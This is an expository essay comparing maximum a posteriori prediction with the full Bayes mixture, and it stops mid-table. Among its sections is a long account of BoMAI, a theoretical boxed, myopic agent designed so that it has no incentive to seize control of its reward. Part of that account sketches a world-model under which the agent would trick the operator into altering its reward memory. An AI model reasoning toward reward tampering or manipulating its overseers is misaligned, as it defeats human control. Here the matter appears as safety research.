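# Maximum a posteriori estimates as an approximation to Bayes-optimal reasoning

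## Predicting with one hypothesis or with all of them

Bayesian inference is a way of reasoning under uncertainty. A reasoner starts with a set of hypotheses, gives each one a probability, and revises those probabilities by a fixed rule as evidence arrives. To predict what comes next, it averages the forecasts of all the hypotheses, each weighted by its current probability. The averaging becomes expensive when the set is large, so people who build predictive systems usually take a shortcut. They look for the single most probable hypothesis, the maximum a posteriori (MAP) hypothesis, and predict as if it were true. ("A posteriori" here means "after the data".)

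MAP estimation is standard in statistics and machine learning, and ordinary neural network training is nearly an instance of it. But MAP estimation only approximates Bayes-optimal prediction, and the two methods can give opposite answers to the same question.

### The formulas

Sequence prediction is the simplest setting for comparing prediction with one hypothesis to prediction with all of them. An unknown process generates symbols from a finite alphabet, one at a time. After seeing a string x, the reasoner must give a probability to each possible next symbol. A hypothesis Q is anything that assigns a probability Q(x) to every finite string x, such as a biased coin, a weather model, or a computer program with access to random bits. The model class M is the set of hypotheses under consideration. Poland and Hutter, in *Convergence of Discrete MDL for Sequential Prediction*, take M to be countable,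 so its members can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. Each member has a prior weight w(Q) above zero, which is its probability before any data, and the weights sum to at most one.

The Bayes mixture is the weighted average of all the hypotheses:

Bayes(x) = Σ w(Q) · Q(x), summed over every Q in M

Bayes' rule turns the prior weight of a hypothesis into its posterior, the probability it has once x is known:

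w(Q | x) = w(Q) · Q(x) / Bayes(x)

The mixture's probability for a next symbol a is then the average of the individual forecasts, weighted by posterior:

Bayes(a | x) = Σ w(Q | x) · Q(a | x)

The MAP hypothesis is the one with the highest posterior. Since Bayes(x) is the same for every candidate, it drops out of the comparison:

MAP(x) = the Q in M that maximises w(Q) · Q(x)

The formulas have the same form for an agent that acts as well as predicts, but the hypotheses are now world-models, which give the probabilities of observations and rewards for any sequence of actions.

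*Bayesian Learning*, a textbook chapter by Mitchell, gives a numerical example from medicine. A cancer affects 0.8% of a population. A laboratory test detects it in 98% of those who have it and gives a false alarm in 3% of those who do not. For a patient who tests positive, the score w(Q) · Q(x) is 0.008 × 0.98 = 0.0078 for cancer and 0.992 × 0.03 = 0.0298 for no cancer. The MAP hypothesis is therefore "no cancer", and the posterior probability of cancer is 0.21.

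Suppose the patient takes the test again, and that the errors of the two tests are independent. A reasoner using only the MAP hypothesis, no cancer, predicts a second positive with probability 0.03. The mixture gives 0.21 × 0.98 + 0.79 × 0.03, or about 0.23. If the second test is positive, the posterior for cancer rises to roughly 0.90, and cancer becomes the MAP hypothesis. The MAP forecast of a positive on the next test then rises from 0.03 to 0.98, while the mixture's forecast rises from 0.23 to 0.88.

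### A probable hypothesis with an improbable prediction

In the medical case, the two methods agree on the likelier result of the second test, but they can also disagree. In an example from Mitchell, three hypotheses have posteriors 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. The first assigns probability 1 to the next symbol being 1, and the other two assign probability 1 to it being 0. A MAP reasoner uses the first hypothesis and predicts 1. The mixture gives 0 a probability of 0.6, so the MAP prediction is more likely wrong than right, given the reasoner's own evidence.

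The mismatch gets worse with more hypotheses, because the most probable one can still be very improbable. Suppose one hypothesis has posterior probability 0.02 and 98 others have 0.01 each. If the first predicts 1 and the rest predict 0, the MAP reasoner predicts 1, even though its own posterior gives that symbol only a 2% chance.

If the MAP hypothesis has posterior probability p, the mixture equals p times the MAP forecast plus (1 − p) times the pooled forecast of all the other hypotheses. The MAP forecast and the mixture therefore differ by at most 1 − p in the probability they assign to any event. When p is 0.99, the difference is at most one percentage point. When p is small, the approximation is good only if the MAP forecast is close to the pooled forecast of the other hypotheses.

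### What "Bayes-optimal" means

One prediction rule averages over all hypotheses and then picks the most probable outcome. Mitchell states that no other method with the same hypotheses and prior knowledge can beat this rule on average. The average is taken over the reasoner's own prior, so if someone repeatedly drew a true hypothesis at random according to that prior and generated data from it, the rule would make the fewest mistakes overall. For any single true hypothesis, another rule may do better, such as one that favoured that hypothesis from the start. An agent that acts is Bayes-optimal if it maximises expected reward under the mixture of all hypotheses, taking into account what it will learn later.

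A Bayes-optimal reasoner can still be wrong, and can even perform badly. Leike and Hutter (2015) showed how badly in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, which studies AIXI, Hutter's theoretical agent that is Bayes-optimal over the class of all computable environments. They take any computable policy, however foolish, and construct an environment that behaves normally as long as the agent follows the policy. After the first deviation, it gives zero reward forever, a state they call "hell". They then build a prior that gives this environment nearly all the weight and the ordinary mixture a share of about ε.

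As long as the agent follows the policy, the threatening environment and the ordinary mixture predict the same observations, so no evidence shifts weight from one to the other. The agent expects less than ε from deviating, so it is Bayes-optimal to keep following the policy as long as it expects more than ε from doing so. Leike and Hutter also show that for any policy and any ε there is a prior under which AIXI's reward in every environment is within ε of what the policy would have earned. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) restates the negative result and describes added exploration as a way to ease the problem.

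The choice of universal prior matters less for pure prediction than for action. Leike and Hutter recall that changing the reference computer that defines such a prior changes the number of errors on a computable deterministic sequence only by a constant. They show that no comparable theorem can exist for AIXI's actions. A MAP reasoner also starts from a prior, and the Bayes-optimal reasoning it is said to approximate is optimal only relative to that prior.

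### The shortest description

The MAP rule has a second life under another name. Taking logarithms does not change which hypothesis scores highest, and putting a minus sign in front turns the largest score into the smallest:

MAP(x) = the Q that maximises w(Q) · Q(x)

= the Q that minimises −log₂ w(Q) − log₂ Q(x)

In information theory, the best code uses −log₂ p bits for a message of probability p. The first term is therefore the length of a description of the hypothesis, and the second is the length of a description of the data given the hypothesis. The two-part minimum description length (MDL) principle, a formal version of Ockham's razor, is to choose the hypothesis with the shortest total. *Discrete MDL Predicts in Total Variation* (Hutter, 2009) uses the same identity to extend a theorem about MDL to MAP.

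In the three-hypothesis example, the hypothesis with a posterior of 0.4 has a description only about 0.4 bits shorter (log₂(4/3)) than one with a posterior of 0.3. The MAP prediction depends entirely on this small difference.

Mitchell illustrates the trade-off with decision trees, which classify cases by a series of questions. A tree that misclassifies some training cases needs a list of exceptions. Each entry takes at most log₂ m bits to identify the misclassified case among m, plus log₂ k bits to give its correct class among k. With a thousand cases and two classes, that is about eleven bits per exception. An extra branch that takes thirty bits to describe therefore shortens the total description if it removes three errors, but not if it removes two.

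He warns that the argument shows only that MDL picks the MAP hypothesis when the code lengths match the probabilities. It does not prove that short hypotheses are best, and it gives no reason to prefer the hypothesis MDL picks under an arbitrary code.

In a footnote, Poland and Hutter concede that the estimator they call MDL is, strictly speaking, a MAP estimator, and they give two reasons why information theorists and statisticians would not call it MDL in the strong sense. First, many people associate MDL with one specific prior, whereas Poland and Hutter allow any. Second, the two-part code is wasteful. Once the receiver knows which hypothesis the sender chose, it can rule out all data that would have led to a different choice, and a more efficient code would not reserve codewords for them. Poland and Hutter keep the name because most of the literature uses it.

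### One search or one search per symbol

There is more than one way to turn a MAP hypothesis into a forecast. The static method finds the best hypothesis for the past and lets it predict:

Static(a | x) = Q(xa) / Q(x), where Q = MAP(x)

The dynamic method runs a new search for every possible next symbol. Let Best(x) be the highest score that any hypothesis reaches on x, that is, the maximum of w(Q) · Q(x). Then:

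Dynamic(a | x) = Best(xa) / Best(x)

In the three-hypothesis example, the static method gives 1 a probability of one and 0 a probability of zero. The dynamic method compares the best score for "x then 1", which is proportional to 0.4, with the best score for "x then 0", which is proportional to 0.3. Dividing each by 0.4 gives 1 and 0.75. These add up to more than one, so they are rescaled to 0.57 and 0.43. The dynamic forecast is much less extreme than the static one, but it still wrongly favors 1 because it takes a maximum where the mixture takes a sum, so the two hypotheses that predict 0 count no more than one of them would alone.

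Poland and Hutter describe the dynamic method as the closest counterpart to the mixture. They also define a hybrid, which searches anew for each symbol but leaves the prior weights out of the final ratio, and find that it predicts worse than either. In a later paper, *Strong Asymptotic Assertions for Discrete MDL in Regression and Classification* (2005), they judge that the dynamic method takes almost as much computation as the full mixture, and call the static version the common way of using MDL for prediction.

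Static MDL is common in practice. Poland and Hutter remark in their earlier paper that someone who trains a neural network with a penalty against overfitting, and then predicts with that one network, is doing static MDL or at least approximating it. In *Should We Learn Most Likely Functions or Parameters?*, Qiu, Rudner and colleagues (2023) explain the correspondence with MAP estimation. The usual training loss is the negative logarithm of a posterior. Squared error corresponds to Gaussian noise in the data, and weight decay, the penalty on large parameters, corresponds to a Gaussian prior centred on zero. Minimising the sum of the two is MAP estimation over the parameters.

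### Other ways to pick a single answer

MAP has several relatives that also replace the full posterior by one hypothesis or one number.

Maximum likelihood chooses the hypothesis that makes the data most probable and ignores the prior. It coincides with MAP when all prior weights are equal, which is impossible for a countably infinite class because equal positive weights would sum to infinity. In the medical case, maximum likelihood picks cancer because the data have probability 0.98 under cancer and 0.03 under no cancer, while MAP picks no cancer. In terms of description length, maximum likelihood counts the bits needed to encode the data given the hypothesis, but not the bits needed to encode the hypothesis itself.

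The posterior mean averages the values of a parameter. *On Reparameterization Invariant Bayesian Point Estimates and Credible Regions* (2021) sets out how the choice between mean, median and mode depends on the penalty for error: the posterior mean is best under squared error, the median under absolute error, and the mode, which is the MAP estimate, under a penalty that treats every miss alike. Predicting with the posterior mean differs from predicting with the mixture, which averages the forecasts of all the hypotheses. Suppose a coin is equally likely to be two-headed or two-tailed. The posterior mean for the chance of heads is one half, and a coin with that chance of heads would show the same face on two tosses only half the time. The mixture gives two matching tosses a probability of one, because both hypotheses predict them with certainty.

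Sampling from the posterior, which Mitchell calls the Gibbs algorithm, draws one hypothesis at random according to its posterior probability and predicts with it. He reports a result by Haussler and colleagues that, under certain conditions, this method's expected error is at most twice that of the Bayes-optimal classifier if the truth is drawn from the prior. MAP has no such bound on a single prediction. In the three-hypothesis example, the expected error rates are 40% for the mixture's choice, 48% for sampling and 60% for MAP. In the example with 99 hypotheses, they are 2%, about 4% and 98%. MAP can do far worse than sampling because sampling usually picks a hypothesis that agrees with the majority.

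### Why the scale of a parameter matters

Many models have continuous parameters, and their MAP estimates have the defect of depending on the scale used to express those parameters. Each value of a continuous parameter has a probability density rather than a positive probability. Density is probability per unit of length, so stretching the scale in one region lowers the density there. The MAP estimate is the value with the highest density, and stretching can change which value that is. The mixture adds up areas under the density curve, which stay the same however the scale is stretched.

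*Invariant Bayesian estimation on manifolds* gives a common example in which the MAP estimate of a Gaussian's spread depends on whether the spread is described by the standard deviation σ or the variance σ². The density for the variance is the density for σ divided by 2σ, which shifts the MAP estimate towards a smaller spread.

Qiu and colleagues give a sharper example, in which they take a parameter θ with a standard Gaussian prior and rewrite the model in terms of 1/θ. The density of 1/θ, written as a function of θ, is proportional to θ² exp(−θ²/2). Before any data arrive, the original version peaks at zero and the rewritten version peaks at plus and minus √2, although both describe the same beliefs. When they fitted a curve to noisy data both ways, the original version favored small weights, while the inverted one produced a less smooth curve built from more components. They also show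 that transforming θ to (θ − θ₀)³ makes MAP return θ₀ regardless of the data.

It is less clear how much this matters to practitioners. Qiu and colleagues themselves note that nobody changes a network's parameterization during training, and that the field has tuned its methods to the standard parameterizations. They also tested the obvious remedy, looking for the most probable function instead of the most probable parameters. This removes the dependence on scale, but it has its own failure modes and its result is not necessarily closer to the Bayesian average.

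Countable classes avoid the defect because each hypothesis has a probability rather than a density, so relabeling it leaves w(Q) · Q(x) unchanged. *Measuring Statistical Evidence* (2024) treats the problem as subtle and as one that disappears once the parameter takes a meaningful set of discrete values. Hutter calls countability the most severe restriction of his theorem but suggests ways to work within it, such as allowing only computable parameter values. The choice of scale still matters, since evenly spaced values of θ and evenly spaced values of 1/θ are different classes, but it becomes an explicit part of the prior.

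In countable classes, the MAP hypothesis can still depend on how the hypotheses are listed. Suppose that the second and third hypotheses in the small example are the same distribution under two names. If that distribution is listed once, it has a posterior of 0.6 and is the MAP hypothesis, but listing it twice splits the 0.6 between two entries, and a hypothesis with 0.4 becomes the MAP hypothesis instead. The mixture gives the same forecast either way. Such duplicates are normal. Poland and Hutter point out, for example, that swapping two hidden units in a layer of a neural network leaves its behaviour unchanged.

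### Why anyone settles for one hypothesis

Practitioners use a MAP estimate instead of the full Bayesian mixture because it takes less computation. Poland and Hutter note that the mixture is often intractable and sometimes hard even to approximate. According to Mitchell, the computation generally grows in proportion to the number of hypotheses, and the forecasts must be combined again for each new case. *A Hierarchical Bayesian Framework for Constructing Sparsity-inducing Priors* (2010) lists the faults of MAP estimates but defends its own use of them, mainly on computational grounds.

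Finding the best hypothesis also takes computation. A brute-force search scores every candidate, and practical methods search only part of the class. The same 2010 paper states that its procedure may stop at a local peak of the posterior and miss the highest one. But once the search is over, only one model has to be stored and run.

Using one hypothesis saves the most computation when a system plans. To compare two courses of action under the mixture, an agent has to simulate each one under every hypothesis and update the hypotheses' weights after every simulated observation. With only the MAP hypothesis, it needs one simulator and no weight updates. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) describes a theoretical agent that plans with only its most probable world-model.

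## An agent that plans with its most probable world-model

Cohen and colleagues designed the agent, BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence), to address a safety problem. An agent that maximises reward over its whole lifetime has a reason to take control of whatever supplies the reward. BoMAI maximises reward only within the current episode, which takes place in a sealed room. It prints text on a screen, and a human operator in the room types replies and enters rewards between 0 and 1. Opening the door ends the episode. Nothing BoMAI prints can affect the outside world until the door opens, and by then BoMAI can't earn any more reward in that episode.

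BoMAI is a mathematical definition that Cohen and colleagues call "wildly intractable". They made the definition exact so that they could prove theorems about it, and they hope BoMAI's safety features will carry over to agents that people can build.

### Planning with one world-model

Each episode has m time steps. At every step the agent takes an action, then receives an observation and a reward. The model class M is a countable set of world-models, each with a positive prior weight.

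At the start of an episode, BoMAI takes the history h of all earlier episodes and finds the MAP world-model, MAP(h). It then finds the best policy, where a policy is a rule for choosing actions in every situation that could arise:

π* = the policy that maximises the expected sum of the episode's m rewards if MAP(h) is true

BoMAI keeps the same world-model until the episode ends, even if it observes something surprising, though its policy can still react to events. This is static MAP prediction used for planning, since the agent searches for a hypothesis once and then uses it to forecast m steps. Exact planning still takes a lot of computation. With two possible actions at each of 20 steps, there are about a million action sequences to compare.

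### Exploring with all of them

An agent that always follows π* may never learn that another action yields more reward. BoMAI therefore lets a human mentor, who is not the operator, choose every action in some episodes. In the comments on his forum post *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*, Cohen (2019) explained that he did not let the agent explore by itself because, under the more sophisticated exploration rules he had considered, an agent would try even catastrophic actions to check whether they led to high reward.

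Besides its class of world-models, BoMAI has a class of policies that the mentor might be following, each with its own prior weight. The agent updates these policy weights only after exploratory episodes, because the other episodes contain no evidence about the mentor's choices. The posterior of a pair (Q, π), which is the probability that world-model Q and mentor policy π are both true, is the product of their separate posteriors.

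Before each episode, BoMAI calculates how much it expects to learn if the mentor takes over:

IG(h) = Σ Bayes(x | h) · Σ w(Q, π | h, x) · log [w(Q, π | h, x) / w(Q, π | h)]

The outer sum runs over every possible exploratory episode x. The inner sum runs over every pair (Q, π) and is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far the posterior would move if x happened. BoMAI explores with probability min(1, η · IG(h)), where η is a positive constant.

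Suppose the agent knows the mentor's policy, considers two world-models equally probable, and would learn which is true from one exploratory episode. The expected information gain is log 2, or about 0.69 using natural logarithms, so with η = 1 the agent explores with probability 0.69. If one world-model instead has a posterior of 0.99, the expected gain and the exploration probability are both 0.056.

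This calculation uses the full posterior. The MAP hypothesis alone would not work, because an agent certain of one world-model and one mentor policy would expect to learn nothing and would never explore. BoMAI therefore uses MAP to choose actions and the Bayes mixture to decide when to ask for help. To calculate the information gain exactly, it has to forecast every possible episode under every pair of world-model and mentor policy, then update all the weights. Using MAP reduces the computation needed for planning, but the agent still has to compute the posterior.

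Cohen and colleagues note that the operators could dismiss the mentor once they were satisfied with the agent's performance, but they would lose any guarantee that it would keep improving. The agent would no longer need the information gain, though it would still have to search for the MAP world-model before every episode.

### Four theorems

The theorems assume what Cohen and colleagues call prior support, meaning that the true environment is in M and the mentor's true policy is in the class of mentor policies. This assumption makes BoMAI intractable, because a class that is sure to contain the true environment has to be huge, such as the class of all computable world-models, and the true world-model has to simulate the entire world. The prior must also have finite entropy, so the agent starts with only a finite amount to learn.

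By the first theorem, exploration fades. If p is the exploration probability in each episode, the expected sum of p² over all episodes is finite. In each episode, the agent expects to gain at least p · IG of information, and since p is at most η · IG, this is at least p²/η. The expected gains over all episodes add up to at most the entropy of the prior. This limit holds on average over the agent's own mixture, in which the true environment and the true mentor policy together have weight s, the product of their prior weights. Under the true environment and mentor policy, the expected sum of p² is therefore at most η · entropy / s.

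That bound can be very large. If η is 1, the entropy is 100 and s is one in a million, the sum of p² is at most 100 million. The expected number of exploratory episodes among the first n is then at most 10,000 · √n, which is less than n only when n exceeds 100 million. The theorem also allows exploration to continue forever. Exploration probabilities of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on would satisfy it and produce about 14 exploratory episodes in the first million.

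The next result concerns predictions about what would happen if the mentor were in charge. With probability 1, the probabilities that the MAP world-model gives to the events of an episode under the mentor's policy approach the true ones. The proof shows that a persistent error would keep exploration going:

1. Suppose the MAP world-model and the true one differ by at least ε in the probability they give to some course of events x. At least one of them gives x a probability of ε or more.
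2. The posterior of the truth never falls below some positive number z, and the MAP world-model is at least as probable as the true one. The mixture therefore gives x a probability of at least zε.
3. If x happened, Bayes' rule would change the ratio between the two models' posteriors by a factor of at least 1/(1 − ε), so at least one posterior would move noticeably.
4. The expected information gain is therefore at least ½ · z³ · ε · (1 − √(1 − ε))². As long as the error lasts, the exploration probability cannot fall to zero, which contradicts the first theorem.

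The guaranteed gain can be tiny. With z = 0.01 and an error of ten percentage points, it is about one in eight billion. Cohen and colleagues add that the agent cannot compute this bound, because it does not know z.

The third result gives the same guarantee for the agent's own policy π*, and its proof uses a 2009 theorem of Hutter's. The theorem states that a MAP predictor's probabilities for a sequence converge to the true ones if the true hypothesis has a positive prior weight. To apply this to an agent, Cohen and colleagues imagine an outside observer who predicts BoMAI's whole record of actions, observations and rewards. The observer has one hypothesis for each world-model, with the same prior weight as that model, and always has the same MAP hypothesis as the agent. By Hutter's theorem, the observer's predictions converge to the truth for BoMAI's actual behaviour, which is a blend of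 π* and the mentor's policy. Once the exploration probability is below one half, the error for π* alone is at most twice the error for the blend, so it also goes to zero.

The last theorem is that, in the limit, BoMAI's expected reward per episode is at least as high as the mentor's would be. The MAP world-model eventually predicts accurately for both π* and the mentor's policy, so it also estimates their expected rewards accurately. BoMAI chooses π* because it maximizes expected reward under that world-model. If each estimate is within ε/2 of the truth, the true expected reward of π* is at most ε below that of the mentor's policy. Cohen and colleagues call this human-level intelligence. The theorem does not compare BoMAI with policies that neither it nor the mentor follows, and the agent's predictions about those policies may remain wrong.

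### A prior that penalises computation

Sometimes two world-models fit the data equally well, and the prior alone determines which has the higher posterior. In an example from Cohen and colleagues, the reward in one world-model is the number the operator enters, and in another it is the number stored in the computer's memory. The two fit the history equally well if nobody has ever tampered with the memory. An agent that planned with the second might try to trick the operator into having the memory altered once the operator has left the room. Cohen and colleagues redesigned their prior several times, trying to make it favour world-models in which the agent has no such incentive.

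The 2019 version penalised computation time. Each world-model was a Turing machine, an idealised computer, with a limit on the number of steps it could take per episode. Cohen explained in the comments on *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI* that the prior weight depended on the Kolmogorov complexity of the machine's description, which is the length of the shortest program that prints it. A longer program lowered the weight, and a factor β between 0 and 1 lowered it further for higher step limits.

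Cohen was using MAP, so he could not use the existing speed prior, which also penalises slow programs but gives zero probability to every infinite sequence. He explained that a full mixture still predicts surprisingly well under that prior, and a MAP predictor does well when the truth has a positive prior weight, but as far as he could tell, combining MAP with the speed prior fails. He therefore limited the steps per episode instead of the total, so that the true environment could run forever and still have a positive weight. A slow world-model then incurs the penalty once, while its advantage in accuracy grows with every episode.

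Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, pointed out in the same thread that this prior would behave strangely for a very long time. He assumed that a faithful physical simulation takes at least 10¹⁵ steps per episode and that β is below 0.999, so the penalty would divide the simulation's prior weight by at least e to the power 10¹². Another world-model could avoid most of the penalty by computing the predictions for the first N episodes in advance and storing them in a table. The prior did not penalise the time needed to build the table, and the program that builds it is hardly longer than the simulation program, because even an enormous N can have a short description. Christiano estimated that the faithful simulation would outweigh this model only once N exceeded the busy beaver number for 10¹², which comes from a function that grows faster than any computable one. Cohen replied that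 he did not recall noticing how bad the problem was before the limit. In a May 2019 update, he reported that the prior now depended on the number of states in the Turing machine instead of its description length.

The 2020 paper's prior penalises memory instead of time, and Cohen called it "totally different, and much better". Each Turing machine now alternates between two phases. Between episodes, it has unlimited memory and can update its simulation of the outside world. During an episode, it can use only ℓ memory cells, and its prior weight is proportional to β^ℓ. A world-model needs extra cells to simulate the outside world during the episode, but not to treat it as frozen until the episode ends. Each extra cell is equivalent to adding log₂(1/β) bits to the world-model's description length, which is one bit if β is 1/2 and ten bits if β is 1/1024.

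The 2020 paper did not specify how the prior depends on the machine itself. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021), in *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*, completed the definition. They count a machine's internal states as memory too, since doubling the number of states S is equivalent to adding one cell. The prior weight is proportional to

β^(ℓ + log₂ S) / (S² · N(S))

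where N(S) is the number of machines with S states. Dividing by N(S) shares the weight equally among machines with the same number of states and the same ℓ, and the factor S² makes larger machines less probable. They also prove that this prior has finite entropy, as the theorems require.

Cohen and colleagues use Hutter's 2009 paper again to prove a safety theorem based on the memory penalty. The probability that a rival hypothesis makes the history at least c times as likely as the truth does, infinitely often, is at most 1/c. A small enough β gives the true world-model so much more prior weight than all the world-models that need more memory combined that those models will probably stop being MAP at some point. They then assume that a sufficiently accurate world-model needs more memory than the true one if its rewards depend on the agent's effects on the outside world. Under this assumption,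 BoMAI probably stops planning with such world-models eventually. The participants in the 2019 thread disagreed about what misleading world-models might do before then.

### The claim that BoMAI would be vastly superhuman

The reward theorem guarantees only that BoMAI will eventually do about as well as its mentor or better. Cohen expects it to do far better, as he explained in the comments on *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*. Christiano had asked why someone with an excellent model of physics should not simulate a human and give the simulation a long time to think. Cohen began his reply with "I know I don't prove it" and said that BoMAI "would be vastly superhuman" because it approaches Bayes-optimal reasoning about its observations. He added in brackets that it does so "because MAP → Bayes".

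Cohen expected BoMAI to begin with crude models of its environment and of the mentor, because the prior penalised slow world-models and the agent would need evidence before it adopted one. He thought it would far surpass human performance even at this stage, long before it could simulate other people perfectly. He pointed out that humans perform at a human level with very rough simulations of one another, and concluded that BoMAI was much more competitive than a simulated human with time to think.

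Christiano replied that the comparison depends on how long the simulated humans have to think. Cohen explained that by competitiveness he meant usefulness per unit of computation. Christiano objected that BoMAI searches through an exponentially large number of action sequences, and doubted that the result would be smarter than an equally large group of humans. Cohen acknowledged that he had not solved how to build general intelligence with a feasible amount of computation. He expected a practical version to replace the exhaustive search with something like Monte Carlo tree search, which samples possible futures.

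In another part of the thread, he described how the agent might reason well without ever finding the true world-model, in an argument he labelled "Epistemic status: shady". He imagined restricting the class to world-models that use at most k steps of computation and treating the best approximation in that class as the truth. His intuition was that the same theorems would then hold, with the best k-step model in place of the true environment, and that the agent would reach its limit much sooner, though at a lower level of intelligence. He thought this should be enough for practical intelligence once k exceeded the computation done by a human brain.

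Cohen and colleagues make the prediction in their 2020 paper, where they call it speculation. They expect BoMAI to earn vastly superhuman reward because it does "optimal inference and planning" with the kinds of observations that people routinely make, and they suspect that no human learns nearly everything that could be learned from them. In their example, if the operator supplied enough data relevant to cancer, BoMAI would learn to predict the effects of treatments and could propose groundbreaking research, even if its mentor were not especially good at studying cancer. They do not mention the step from MAP to Bayes in this passage. They repeat the passage almost word for word in their 2021 paper, still calling the prediction speculation.

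## Whether MAP predictions converge to Bayesian ones

Cohen's remark "MAP → Bayes" leaves open what converges to what. The provable version has two halves: under certain conditions, the forecasts of the MAP hypothesis approach the true probabilities, and so do the forecasts of the Bayes mixture. Two forecasts that both end up close to the truth also end up close to each other. For any history x,

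d(MAP, Bayes | x) ≤ d(MAP, truth | x) + d(truth, Bayes | x)

where d is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. If the MAP forecast is within 0.01 of the truth and the mixture is within 0.02, they are within 0.03 of each other. This argument does not require the MAP hypothesis to have a high posterior. It does require both predictors to reach the truth, so it fails wherever one of them doesn't.

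### The next symbol and the whole future

Convergence in total variation is a demanding standard because the events in the definition of d can concern the entire future. Suppose a source produces only ones, and after n ones a predictor assigns probability (n+1)/(n+2) to the next symbol being a one. After 98 ones, this probability is 99%, and the error on the next symbol shrinks to zero as n grows. But the predictor's probability that the next k symbols are all ones is (n+1)/(n+k+1), which goes to zero as k grows. It therefore assigns probability 1 to a zero eventually appearing, while the true probability is 0, so its total variation distance from the truth is 1 for every n.

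Hutter mentions the same difficulty, traditionally called the black raven paradox, as the problem of deciding how probable it is that all ravens are black after seeing some number of black ones. A predictor merges with the truth if the total variation distance between them goes to zero, so a merging predictor eventually gets such questions right too.

An agent that plans far ahead needs this stronger kind of accuracy. If each reward lies between 0 and 1 and the agent discounts future rewards by a factor γ per step, an error of d in total variation changes the expected total by at most d/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99, the total can be as high as 100, and an error of 0.001 changes its expected value by at most 0.1. Hutter uses this inequality to show that the MAP estimate of a fixed policy's value converges to the true value. However, forecasts for actions the policy never takes may remain untested.

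### The merging theorem of 1962

David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved the basic result, which Hutter restates. Let P be the true distribution and Q the predictor's. If every event with probability zero under Q also has probability zero under P, then Q merges with P, with probability 1 under P. Hutter credits Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer (1994) with the converse, that Q merges with P only if this condition holds.

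The Bayes mixture satisfies the condition at once. It is a weighted sum in which the truth is one of the terms, so for any event A

Bayes[A] ≥ w(P) · P[A]

If the left side is zero and w(P) is positive, even if only one in a million, then P[A] must be zero. The data need not be independent, and the source may change over time, even irreversibly.

The ratio Q(x)/P(x) shows why it is enough to rule nothing out. When the data x come from P, the expected value of this ratio never rises as x grows, and by the martingale convergence theorem the ratio settles at a finite limit. Under Blackwell and Dubins's condition, that limit is above zero. Each new stretch of data multiplies the ratio by Q's probability for that stretch divided by P's. Once the ratio has nearly settled, say at 0.2, these two probabilities must be almost equal for nearly everything that P is likely to produce, because otherwise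 the ratio would keep changing.

### Hutter's theorem for a finite class

Hutter proved in 2009 that MAP predictions also merge with the truth, provided that the hypothesis class is countable and contains the truth with positive weight. He assumes nothing else about the hypotheses.

The result is easiest to see when every hypothesis deterministically predicts a single infinite sequence. The MAP hypothesis is then the one with the highest prior weight among those the data have not contradicted. If the true hypothesis has a prior weight of 0.01, fewer than 100 hypotheses can have a higher weight. Each of these that differs from the truth eventually makes a wrong prediction and is ruled out. Once they have all been ruled out, the true hypothesis is the MAP hypothesis.

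Data from a random source seldom contradict a hypothesis outright, so Hutter's proof looks at ratios that fall to zero. For a finite class it goes as follows:

1. Take any hypothesis Q and follow the ratio Q(x)/P(x). With probability 1 it converges to some limit g. Q can be the MAP hypothesis only while w(Q) · Q(x) is at least w(P) · P(x), which means while the ratio is at least w(P)/w(Q).
2. If g is zero, the ratio eventually falls below w(P)/w(Q) and stays below. From then on Q is never the MAP hypothesis again.
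3. If g is above zero, Q merges with the truth on that sequence.
4. Because the class is finite, there is a last moment at which any hypothesis with g = 0 is the MAP hypothesis. After that moment, every choice comes from the group that merges. Each member's distance from the truth goes to zero, and so does the largest of these finitely many distances.

Two coins illustrate the second step. The true coin is fair, and Q lands heads 60% of the time. On typical data the ratio shrinks by about 2% per toss. Even if Q starts with a thousand times the prior weight of the truth, its posterior weight typically falls below the truth's after about 340 tosses.

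The third step needs more than the 1962 theorem, because the limit of Q may be positive on some sequences and zero on others. Hutter therefore defines a third distribution, P′, which is the truth conditioned on the limit being positive. P and Q both satisfy Blackwell and Dubins's condition with respect to P′, so both merge with P′, and therefore with each other, on those sequences.

### Why MAP is harder than the mixture

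With infinitely many hypotheses, the fourth step no longer works. Each hopeless rival still has a last moment as the MAP hypothesis, but there may be no last moment for all of them together, because new rivals could take turns forever. Hutter shows that this is unlikely by cutting the class in two. He keeps a finite list of hypotheses that includes the truth and lumps all the others into a tail with total prior weight δ. The best score in the tail can't exceed the sum of all the scores in the tail, which is

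δ · T(x)

where T is the Bayes mixture of the tail alone. A member of the tail can therefore be the MAP hypothesis only if T(x)/P(x) is at least w(P)/δ. T is a single proper distribution, and the probability that such a ratio reaches a level c infinitely often is at most 1/c. The probability that the tail keeps supplying MAP hypotheses is thus at most δ/w(P). If the truth has a prior weight of 0.01 and the tail has 0.0001, it is at most 1%. In the other 99% of cases, the choice eventually comes from the finite list, where the earlier proof applies. Hutter can make the tail as light as he likes by lengthening the list, so convergence has probability 1.

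The proof handles the hard step by replacing a maximum with a sum, which turns part of the MAP problem into a Bayesian one. The 1962 theorem is not enough on its own because it compares two fixed distributions. A mixture stays fixed for the whole sequence, but a MAP predictor can switch to a different distribution after every observation.

The hypothesis MAP uses at a given moment may even violate Blackwell and Dubins's condition. Poland and Hutter give an example in which a fair coin happens to produce a long run of zeros and the class contains every coin with a computable bias. After a long enough run, the MAP hypothesis is the coin that produces only zeros, which assigns probability zero to a one, though the true probability is one half. The Bayesian mixture never assigns probability zero to an event that has positive probability under the true distribution.

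Neither theorem limits how long convergence can take. In an example of Hutter's, one hypothesis predicts ones forever, and the other predicts n ones followed by zeros. Suppose their prior weights are 0.6 and 0.4 and the second is true. Until the first zero appears, the MAP forecast of the whole future is entirely wrong, and the mixture's total variation distance from the truth is 0.6. Since n can be any number, no bound on the time to convergence holds for all such cases. The total error is bounded only for forecasts a fixed number of steps ahead.

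### Predicting correctly without finding the truth

Merging is a statement about predictions, and the MAP hypothesis can predict correctly without ever being the true one. It need not even settle down. Poland and Hutter construct two hypotheses that take turns forever. In both of them the symbols are independent, and zeros become ever rarer:

| Symbol | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | 6th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
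| Chance of a zero, true source | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/16 | 1/16 | 1/64 | 1/64 |
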